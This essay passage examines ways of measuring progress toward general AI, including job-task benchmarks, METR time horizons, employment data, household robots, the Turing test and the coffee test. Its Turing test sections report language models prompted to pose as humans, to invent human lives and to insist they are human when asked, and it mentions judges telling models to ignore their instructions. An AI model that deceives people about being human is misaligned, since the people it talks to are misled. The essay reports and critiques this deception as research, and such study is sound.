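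The file types also differ. GDPval mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects call for video, architectural drawings or 3D models, and their parts have to fit together. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failures involved amateurish quality, 35.7% missing or truncated work, and 14.8% inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A whole project gives an agent more chances to fail. If an agent gets each part right 90% of the time, it will get all of an eight-part project right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

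Neither benchmark tests a job in Nilsson's sense. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to his standard of doing a job "acceptably", because it measures whether a client would accept the work, while GDPval covers a wider range of occupations. But freelancers also talk to clients, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on this. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that progress on both benchmarks should go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over an entire profession. Some of these limitations may be unavoidable. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that experiments can be tightly controlled or realistic but are rarely both.

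### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may well finish such tasks in ten minutes. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. They fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In early 2025, according to METR's summary, models almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes and rarely succeeded at those that take more than about four hours.

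How much paid work AI systems can do depends heavily on how reliable they have to be. In a simplified version of the curve, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 1/(1 + *t*/*h*). If *h* is 60 minutes, the model has an 80% chance on tasks of 15 minutes and a 90% chance on tasks of just under seven. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, were close to this, at about an hour for 50% reliability and a quarter of an hour for 80%. At 99% reliability, the least a home health aide giving out medicine would need, the formula allows tasks of 36 seconds. That last estimate is unreliable, because measuring a 1% failure rate takes hundreds of attempts. Still, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour fails at half of hour-long tasks, which few employers would accept.

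*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revision of January 2026, estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, after an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that length. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and more that call for judgment. The models did poorly on the tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

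A time horizon for software work may not carry over to other jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the chart as if it showed how soon AI will replace knowledge workers in general. Time horizons assume that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on its freelance projects. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

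Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend overstates progress even in AI companies' own research. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. Another possible objection is that people give a better assistant harder work. If OpenAI's researchers handed over messier tasks in October than in June, the success rate at a given length could stay flat while the systems improved.

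### Trials on office work

Some of the newest results come from AutomationBench, a private benchmark of business workflows run by Zapier, which sells tools for connecting applications. eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench* reproduces a statement from Zapier that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% at the highest effort setting, compared with 28.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also calls the model state-of-the-art on computer use and professional work. That claim compares it with other models, but an employer would want to know how it compares with office staff.

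Epoch AI staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to test whether the models could automate Epoch. The answer in October 2026 was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two newer ones. Again, none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

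Fable 5.2 is the model that completed 41.3% of the freelance projects. The results are compatible because a client buying a $200 logo wants something different from an employer publishing an article under its own name. Epoch's trial is small, covers one unusual workplace, and relies on judges who have a clear stake in whether AI can do their jobs. It is still closer to Nilsson's question than most larger benchmarks, because the people who judged the work are the ones who normally decide whether it is good enough.

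*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, has the broadest sample of occupations. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The study found that AI mostly improves gradually across a broad range of tasks, rather than in sudden leaps on narrow sets of them.

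If they are right, Nilsson's score, the fraction of jobs that machines can do, may be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and AI does each one acceptably 80% of the time. If its failures are independent, it gets through all ten only 11% of the time. At 95% per task, that rises to 60%. Steady progress on tasks, like the progress the workers in the study saw, could therefore leave Nilsson's score close to zero for years and then raise it within a short period.

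### Physical work

None of these benchmarks covers manual jobs, which make up about nine of the 22 in Nilsson's sample. Most of the evidence on robots comes from companies' reports about single tasks. Google DeepMind's robotics model Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on operating production lines at Mercedes-Benz and succeeded 96% of the time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But production lines are among the most predictable workplaces, and a 96% success rate still means 40 failures in every thousand attempts.

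Homes are harder, because each one is laid out differently. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots using its π0.5 model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. They put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. These chores are part of a housekeeper's job, and a test of generality should require doing them in unfamiliar homes. But a housekeeper's full shift involves much more, such as cleaning the bathroom and noticing that a tap is leaking.

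General models have also begun to control robots. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Fable 5.2 can operate physical robots even on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube. Anthropic also says that the model did better than most systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a public benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. That doesn't show that it performs well by human standards, since the other systems may be far worse than a human hand packer. If these claims hold up, they matter for the employment test, because Nilsson hoped for one educable system that could learn any job, and a model that can both draft reports and move a robot arm is a step towards that.

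### What employment figures can and cannot show

Adoption figures are a poor measure of how much paid work AI can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the use of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Adoption is lower among firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) gives figures from a US Census question on which adoption rose from 18% to 22% of firms in eight months. However, a firm counts as an adopter whether AI runs its accounts or one employee occasionally uses a chatbot.

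The most discussed sign that AI is affecting jobs concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists who study payroll records, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement. A plausible explanation is that AI does the routine work that firms used to give to beginners, but less of the work that takes experience. Other changes could also have reduced hiring. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and at about that time technology companies, which have many of the exposed jobs, were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. To separate these explanations, economists need to compare firms that faced the same conditions but adopted AI at different times. Even then, firms that adopted early may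 differ in other ways from those that adopted late.

Announced layoffs are weaker evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about 1% of the roughly ten million people American employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary half-year. The count may be too low because some companies don't disclose that they replaced people with software, or too high because some blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

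Upwork is a useful source of evidence because the Remote Labor Index draws its projects from there. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed more than two million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's profile, education and ratings became worse predictors of who would get the work, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to have started caring less about expertise and more about price. The data end too early to show the effect of recent models, because the best published score on the Remote Labor Index before July 2026 was only 4.17%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presents a study by OpenAI and Upwork that found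 larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Both companies benefit if freelancers see AI as an opportunity, but both findings could easily be true.

There are good reasons why employment might lag behind AI capability. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms had to change their procedures and governments their rules. Davis adds that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of replacing one worker's part in it, so even an accurate score on human tasks may not predict well who loses a job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* instead attributes the muted economic effects to the difference between benchmarks, which favour clean, closed tasks, and real work, which is messy. Flat employment figures are what one would expect whether AI can't do the work yet or it can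 and employers haven't caught up.

Longer-term evidence also suggests caution about using employment to measure automation. In Scholl and Hanson's study of US jobs between 1999 and 2019, increases in a job's automation did not predict its pay or the number of people doing it, so payroll figures alone would not have shown which jobs machines were taking over. Scholl and Hanson took this as a sign that workers have little to fear from more automation, but that is a much stronger conclusion. In those years machines usually took over part of a job and left the rest to people, as with bank tellers, so the study contains little evidence about machines that can do the whole job.

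### How much of Nilsson's list does the evidence cover?

GDPval covers 44 occupations, which would be less than 3% of Nilsson's full list of more than 1,500 jobs even if all 44 were on it. But people in those occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, or nearly 30% of all US wages. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of freelance work on Upwork, but freelancers are a small part of the workforce.

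The benchmarks mainly cover the eight jobs in Nilsson's sample of 22 that a person could do mostly at a desk. The computer programmer is the best covered. The marriage and family counselor is hardly covered, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out work that consists of talking to clients. For the other fourteen jobs, the evidence covers only fragments of the work, such as a robot sorting parts, which is some of what a hand packer does, or tidying a bedroom. The benchmarks therefore test some of the work in roughly 36% of the sampled jobs. The share of jobs that a machine has been shown to do from start to finish is so far closer to zero.

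## What does passing the Turing test show?

Unlike Nilsson's test, the Turing test requires a machine only to seem human in a typed conversation. Language models have passed several versions of it since 2025. How much these results show about the models' general intelligence depends on what Turing claimed his test could show, which rules the experimenters chose, and what it takes to fool a judge.

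### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" because he saw no good way to settle what "machine" and "think" mean. Defining them by ordinary usage would turn the question into an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He instead proposed a party game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place.

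The players only type, so the machine's body does not matter. Turing saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, and he thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The imaginary witness declines to write the sonnet, solves the chess problem, and after about 30 seconds gives the sum as 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

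The paper is not entirely consistent about who plays. In a later passage the machine's opponent is a man, and Turing no longer mentions the woman. Most researchers now use an opponent of either sex, who tries to convince the judge that he or she is human.

### A forecast mistaken for a pass mark

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine would then fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around 2000, not the criterion for passing.

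Under Turing's criterion, the machine has to fool the interrogator as often as men posing as women do. He set no fixed percentage, so if the men succeed in 40% of games, the pass mark is 40%. An examiner would first have to run the game with men and women to find the pass mark, which experimenters rarely do. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing described another version, in which the machine has to fool a considerable proportion of a jury whose members are not experts on machines. The mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed, and said it would take at least a hundred years.

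A well-known claim that a program had passed the Turing test confused Turing's forecast with his criterion. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its programmers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, so that judges would forgive its mistakes. Goostman reached the figure in Turing's forecast, fourteen years later than he predicted, but two-thirds of the judges were not fooled.

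### How the rules change the difficulty

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, sponsored an annual Turing test contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. The most humanlike program each year won a bronze medal. Nobody ever won the silver medal, for a program that could pass in text alone, or the gold, for one that could also pass with sound and pictures. In the early contests each judge had to keep to one topic per contestant, which made the test much easier for the machine. The first winner succeeded partly by imitating human typing errors.

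At that first contest, three judges mistook one of the hidden humans, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and one judge thought that nobody could know so much about it. Researchers call this common mistake the confederate effect, after the human "confederates" who compete against the machines. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which judges recognised the human participants as human only 67% of the time. A machine can therefore do as well as a person without convincing every judge.

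The 2024 experiment used a two-party format, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. This format has no natural pass mark. A trusting judge who calls nine partners in ten human will pass about nine machines in ten. In Turing's three-party format, the judge must decide which of two players is human, so the judge can't call both human and can compare the machine with a real person. But as Temtsin and colleagues note, a five-minute game then has to cover two conversations, so the judge can question the machine less than in a two-party game of the same length.

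Longer games should in principle help the judge. If each answer has a 5% chance of giving the machine away, the judge will catch it in 34% of games with eight answers (1 − 0.95⁸) and in more than 99% of games with a hundred. The calculation assumes that the machine's slips are independent and that the judge notices them, but it explains why sceptics ask for games that last hours rather than minutes.

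In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kurzweil betting that it would. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. Some forecasting questions about AGI also require a long Turing test with determined judges.

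Expert judges may help less than expected, unless their expertise is in machines. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tested PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients were right only about half the time. They knew a lot about paranoia, but the program only had to talk the way they expected a patient to. Incentives could also matter, because a judge who stands to win money for a correct answer has more reason to ask difficult questions than one who is there for course credit.

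### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, ran the best-known Turing test of modern language models and released their first results in 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a study with longer games.

In the original experiment, 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers recruited through Prolific, an online platform, each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side in an interface like an ordinary messaging app, and had up to five minutes. Messages could contain at most 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, because instant answers would have revealed that it was a machine. The 1,023 games that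 Jones and Bergen analysed had a median of eight messages and a median length of 4.2 minutes.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA was included to check that the judges weren't guessing at random. If they had been, they would have picked ELIZA as the human in about half of its games, and a 50% score for the other models would not have been evidence that they could pass as human.

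Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background information such as recent news. In the "persona" prompt, they also told GPT-4.5 and Llama to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge chose it over the real person.

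| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
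| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. The rate without the persona was not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that the model still deserves credit for the result, because every program needs some instructions, and a language model without any would fail by admitting to being an AI. This is a fair reply to the charge of cheating, but they also acknowledge that the models did not work out for themselves how to seem human, even when told the aim of the game. An intelligent person asked to pass as someone else would probably work out how to do it without a script.

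ELIZA's score is a useful check on claims about earlier chatbots. Prolific judges picked it as the human 27% of the time, close to the 30% in Turing's forecast and not far below Goostman's 33%. Some did so because it was unlike the AI systems they knew, including one who said that an AI would not be so rude.

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, poetry and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the model to ignore its instructions, but few did either. It isn't clear that these tricks caused the better results, since skilful judges may have been more likely to try them. Judges who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than the rest, although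 Jones and Bergen did not recruit specialists and offered no reward for being right.

### What a win rate above 50% means

If judges cannot tell the machine from the person, the machine should win about half of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, which means that the judges detected a difference but misread it. Reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. So if passing means being indistinguishable from a person, GPT-4.5 failed, because judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

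Jones and Bergen disagree, because people also differ in how human they seem in a chat. If two real people competed, the more personable one might well win most of the games, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. In their view, judges compare each player with their own idea of how humans and AI systems behave, and a machine can match that idea better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if somebody had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too. This explains the result, but it also means that a score of 73% is not evidence of more intelligence than a score of 50%, since the higher score may show only that the machine is closer to what judges expect of a stranger online.

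The 50% mark also creates a statistical problem. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, so a small experiment is easier to pass than a large one. Llama with its persona passed with the students after winning 49 of 108 games (45%). It would have failed with the same percentage over 1,000 games, because that would have been significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 avoids this problem because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. For closer cases, researchers could decide in advance what range around 50% counts as indistinguishable, and play enough games to show that the true rate lies within it.

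### Longer games and other languages

To find out whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 new Prolific workers. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Llama both passed. Llama's win rate was 56%, down from 65% in the five-minute games with Prolific workers, and ELIZA's was 17%, down from 27%. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

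Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with no time limit: all but one of their judges identified GPT-4-Turbo. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the extra time. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and Jones and Bergen's judges also identified GPT-4o without a persona in 79% of their five-minute games. A fair comparison would vary only the length of the test, using the same model and prompt.

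Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish and expected the model to fail because its training data contained much less Finnish than English. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and used the prompt it suggested instead of writing a persona themselves, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. The model therefore passed, but with so few judges it would have passed even if 23 had been right and 13 wrong.

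The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, much longer than most, but each judge asked only about five questions on average. The machine therefore had fewer chances to slip up than in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, which had a median of 22 messages per conversation. The number of exchanges is probably a better measure of difficulty than duration.

Colloquial language misled many of the Finnish judges. In 23 assessments they took it as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result depends partly on what judges believe AI can do. The same model could therefore pass this year and fail next year, once people learn that it can write slang.

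Other formats give less clear-cut results. In the online game described in *Who are you?*, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Bots fooled players in 40% of the games they played with one. That is more often than Turing forecast, although he was writing about longer games in which the judge compared two players. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to pick out real group discussions from ones generated by a language model. They succeeded 61% of the time, and longer discussions made no significant difference.

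### Could a machine pass without being intelligent?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that would pass any one-hour Turing test. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and the machine stores them all. Whenever the judge types something, the machine looks up a stored conversation whose opening exactly matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it.

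One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Jones and Bergen's players could send at most 300 characters at once. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so there are something like 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sensible messages of that length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the machine could not store even every possible first message, let alone an hour of conversation. Block could answer that his argument is about what the word "intelligence" means, and that an impossible machine is good enough for that. But the size of the table matters a great deal when assessing real machines. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has argued that a machine that passes and is small enough to exist in our universe cannot be doing it by looking everything up. Llama's 405 billion parameters are far too few to store Block's table, although a language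 model can still repeat a good deal of its training data.

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that a computer could pass the Turing test without understanding what it says. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble Chinese symbols into answers as good as a native speaker's. He passes the Turing test in Chinese but understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. The usual objection is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word.

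Turing had already replied to a similar argument by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing wrote that, by that standard, you could be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, and the same is true of other people. He said we normally avoid this problem with the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He also compared the game to an oral exam, in which follow-up questions reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by heart.

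Searle's argument matters less for AGI than for whether machines have minds. Searle stipulates that the room gives perfect answers. If AGI means matching people at mental tasks, a machine that did everything the room does would be well on its way to AGI, whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. The argument counts against the test only if AGI requires understanding or consciousness, and in that case no other behavioural test would do any better.

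### Could an intelligent machine fail?

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test can detect only human intelligence. He imagined islanders who have seen no flying animal except the seagull. They decide that a machine can fly if nobody can tell it apart from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats would fail this test.

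French thought the judge could always expose a machine that had not lived as a human. His questions draw on associations that people pick up without noticing. The judge might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or measure how much faster each player recognises the word "butter" after seeing "bread". Before the game, the judge would put the same questions to a sample of people, then see which player's answers were closer to the sample's.

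Language models have weakened the prediction but not the argument about what the test measures. A model trained on billions of pages of human writing picks up many human associations. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at telling models from people, probably because the training data are full of descriptions of experiences like falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Some gaps may remain, since Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model used the slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear. Few judges survey people first, as French recommended, so the passes so far don't show that models would pass if judges asked his questions.

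The game also rewards lying, because the machine has to invent a human life while the human can tell the truth. The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish test told the model to be a credible ordinary person rather than to seem intelligent or helpful. The model could forget details, dodge questions and change its mind, and it was to say that it was human if anyone asked. In *AI can seem more human than real humans*, a UC San Diego news release about the experiment, Jones says that with the right prompts models can display human traits, including fallibility.

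A machine can fail the Turing test by being too capable. Jones and Bergen's judges were most often right when they picked a player as human because the player didn't know something. A system that answered every question correctly, in perfect prose and in any language, would fail at once unless it hid these abilities. Turing thought a good machine would hide them. If so, the test requires general intelligence plus the willingness and ability to deceive, and a system whose developers trained it never to claim to be human would fail however intelligent it was. Deceiving people takes some intelligence, since the machine has to anticipate what the judge expects. But the ability to deceive is a narrow part of what people mean by AGI, and a developer might reasonably not want to build it.

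### Proposed repairs

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought the original test left out too much. Around 1990 he proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to converse and do everything people can do in the physical world, without people being able to tell its behaviour from a human's. He argued that words have to be connected to things. A system that has only handled text can define "apple" with other words, but a robot that passed the test could also pick an apple out of a bowl. Harnad argued that we would have no better grounds for denying such a robot a mind than for denying our neighbours one.

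The Total Turing Test addresses the complaint that conversation covers only part of intelligence, and no present system would pass it. But it drops the separation of physical from intellectual ability, which Turing saw as an advantage of his game, so a brilliant machine with clumsy hands would fail. It also still requires machines to imitate people, so French's objection applies to it just as much.

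In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test, which does not involve imitation. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". To pass, a machine must produce something, such as a story, that its designers cannot explain from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. The machine must also be able to repeat the result, so that a fluke does not count.

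Whether a modern AI system passes this test depends on what counts as an explanation. The engineers who build a language model can't say why it chose one metaphor over another. If an explanation has to give such reasons, the model passes with almost any poem, and also with almost any mistake. But the engineers can record every multiplication that led to the poem, and if that record counts as an explanation, no program could ever pass. Turing had allowed for machines that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how. He did not treat this as a sign of intelligence, and it is hard to see why it should be one.

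Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed a more practical version in 2014, the Lovelace 2.0 test. A human judge asks for a creative work that meets certain conditions, and adds more each time the machine succeeds. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The score is the number of conditions the machine can meet, so the test can compare systems as well as pass or fail them. But language models can now write stories that meet long lists of conditions, and this is only one ability among many.

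### Is passing necessary or sufficient for AGI?

A machine doesn't have to pass the Turing test to have general intelligence. It could match people at most mental tasks and still fail because it answers too well, won't lie, or lacks the associations that people absorb from living a human life. Turing himself conceded that it was a "very strong" objection that machines might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is very different from what people do. He replied that we needn't worry about this if a machine can play the game well. That reply supports the test as a sufficient condition but doesn't apply to machines that fail.

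Passing is also not sufficient for AGI, at least in the versions of the test researchers have run so far. GPT-4.5 and Llama passed in a study first released in early 2025. That autumn, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both results are possible because judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games, so a machine that couldn't reason or plan would have had little trouble in most of them. Jones and Bergen themselves describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness. They think the results matter chiefly because a model that can pass for a person in a short chat is useful to fraudsters and can replace people in jobs that involve brief conversations.

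A much harder version of the test would be better evidence. A judge with unlimited time could teach the candidate an unfamiliar game and then play it, hand over a contract to review, or come back after a month to see what the candidate remembers. A machine that passed with many determined judges would have most of the mental abilities that people expect of AGI. But nearly all the evidence would come from the tasks, and having to pass as human would mainly give capable machines another way to fail. Two later proposals keep Turing's name but drop this requirement. In Ng's Turing-AGI Test, the machine does several days of work for a judge. In the Modern Turing Test, proposed by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, it has to make money.

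## Can a single task, such as making coffee or earning a degree, prove general intelligence?

Some researchers have looked for a single task that only a generally intelligent machine could do. Such a test would be far quicker to run than trials of Nilsson's 1,500 jobs, and unlike in the Turing test, the machine would not have to pass for human. The two best-known candidates are making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and earning a university degree.

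### The coffee test

In a 2007 interview with *PC World*, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a test in their AGI Roadmap, as an equivalent of the Turing test for machines with bodies. MIRI quotes a shorter version proposed by Goertzel, who co-wrote the roadmap, in which the robot goes into an average American house and figures out how to make coffee.

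In the roadmap's version, the robot starts outside the front door of a typical house or flat. It must ring or knock, explain itself to whoever answers, and wait to be invited in. It must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

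The coffee task combines abilities that researchers usually study separately. The robot needs vision to find its way, recognise objects and understand a gesture towards the right cabinet. It needs fine control and constant feedback to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. It also has to hold a conversation and plan everything from the path of its arm to the order of the brewing steps. Adams and colleagues thought the main advance would be getting these abilities to work together. The robot also has to discover problems for itself, such as a missing filter, whereas in most robotics experiments the researchers define the problem and arrange the scene.

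They also thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. Developers could load the robot with a database of every coffee machine on the market, but programming the movements for each machine in every cramped or cluttered kitchen would cost far too much. They argued that the only economical approach would be to build a robot that can learn, and that this robot could then learn similar household chores. They compared the robot to a ten-year-old, who after a week of practice in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of others.

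The roadmap doesn't specify how many homes the robot has to visit. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) quotes a stricter version that requires success in three unfamiliar places without any mistakes. A robot that succeeds in only half of all homes would still pass that version one time in eight (0.5³). A judge would need many more visits to show that a robot can manage the vast majority of homes, as the ten-year-old can.

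### Has a robot passed it?

Nobody appears to have run the full test, though robots have made coffee under easier conditions. In March 2025, according to Electronics360's *AI robot tackles coffee-making while also tackling real-world challenges* (2025), researchers at the University of Edinburgh presented a robot that makes coffee and adapts to obstacles. It is a single arm controlled by a language model, so it could not have entered a home on its own. Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, can move around a kitchen. Jacobs, in *The age of household robots might finally be here*, describes it filling and tamping the coffee, locking the filter into an espresso machine, and delivering the finished drink. But this was a company demonstration in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, rather than a test in a stranger's home.

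Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single general model makes espresso as reliably as an earlier model trained specially for the task. The most relevant evidence is the robot's attempt to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The coffee test would allow some of this help, because the robot may ask the householder questions. But if the householder has to dictate every step, the robot has not shown that it can plan, which is much of what the test is meant to measure.

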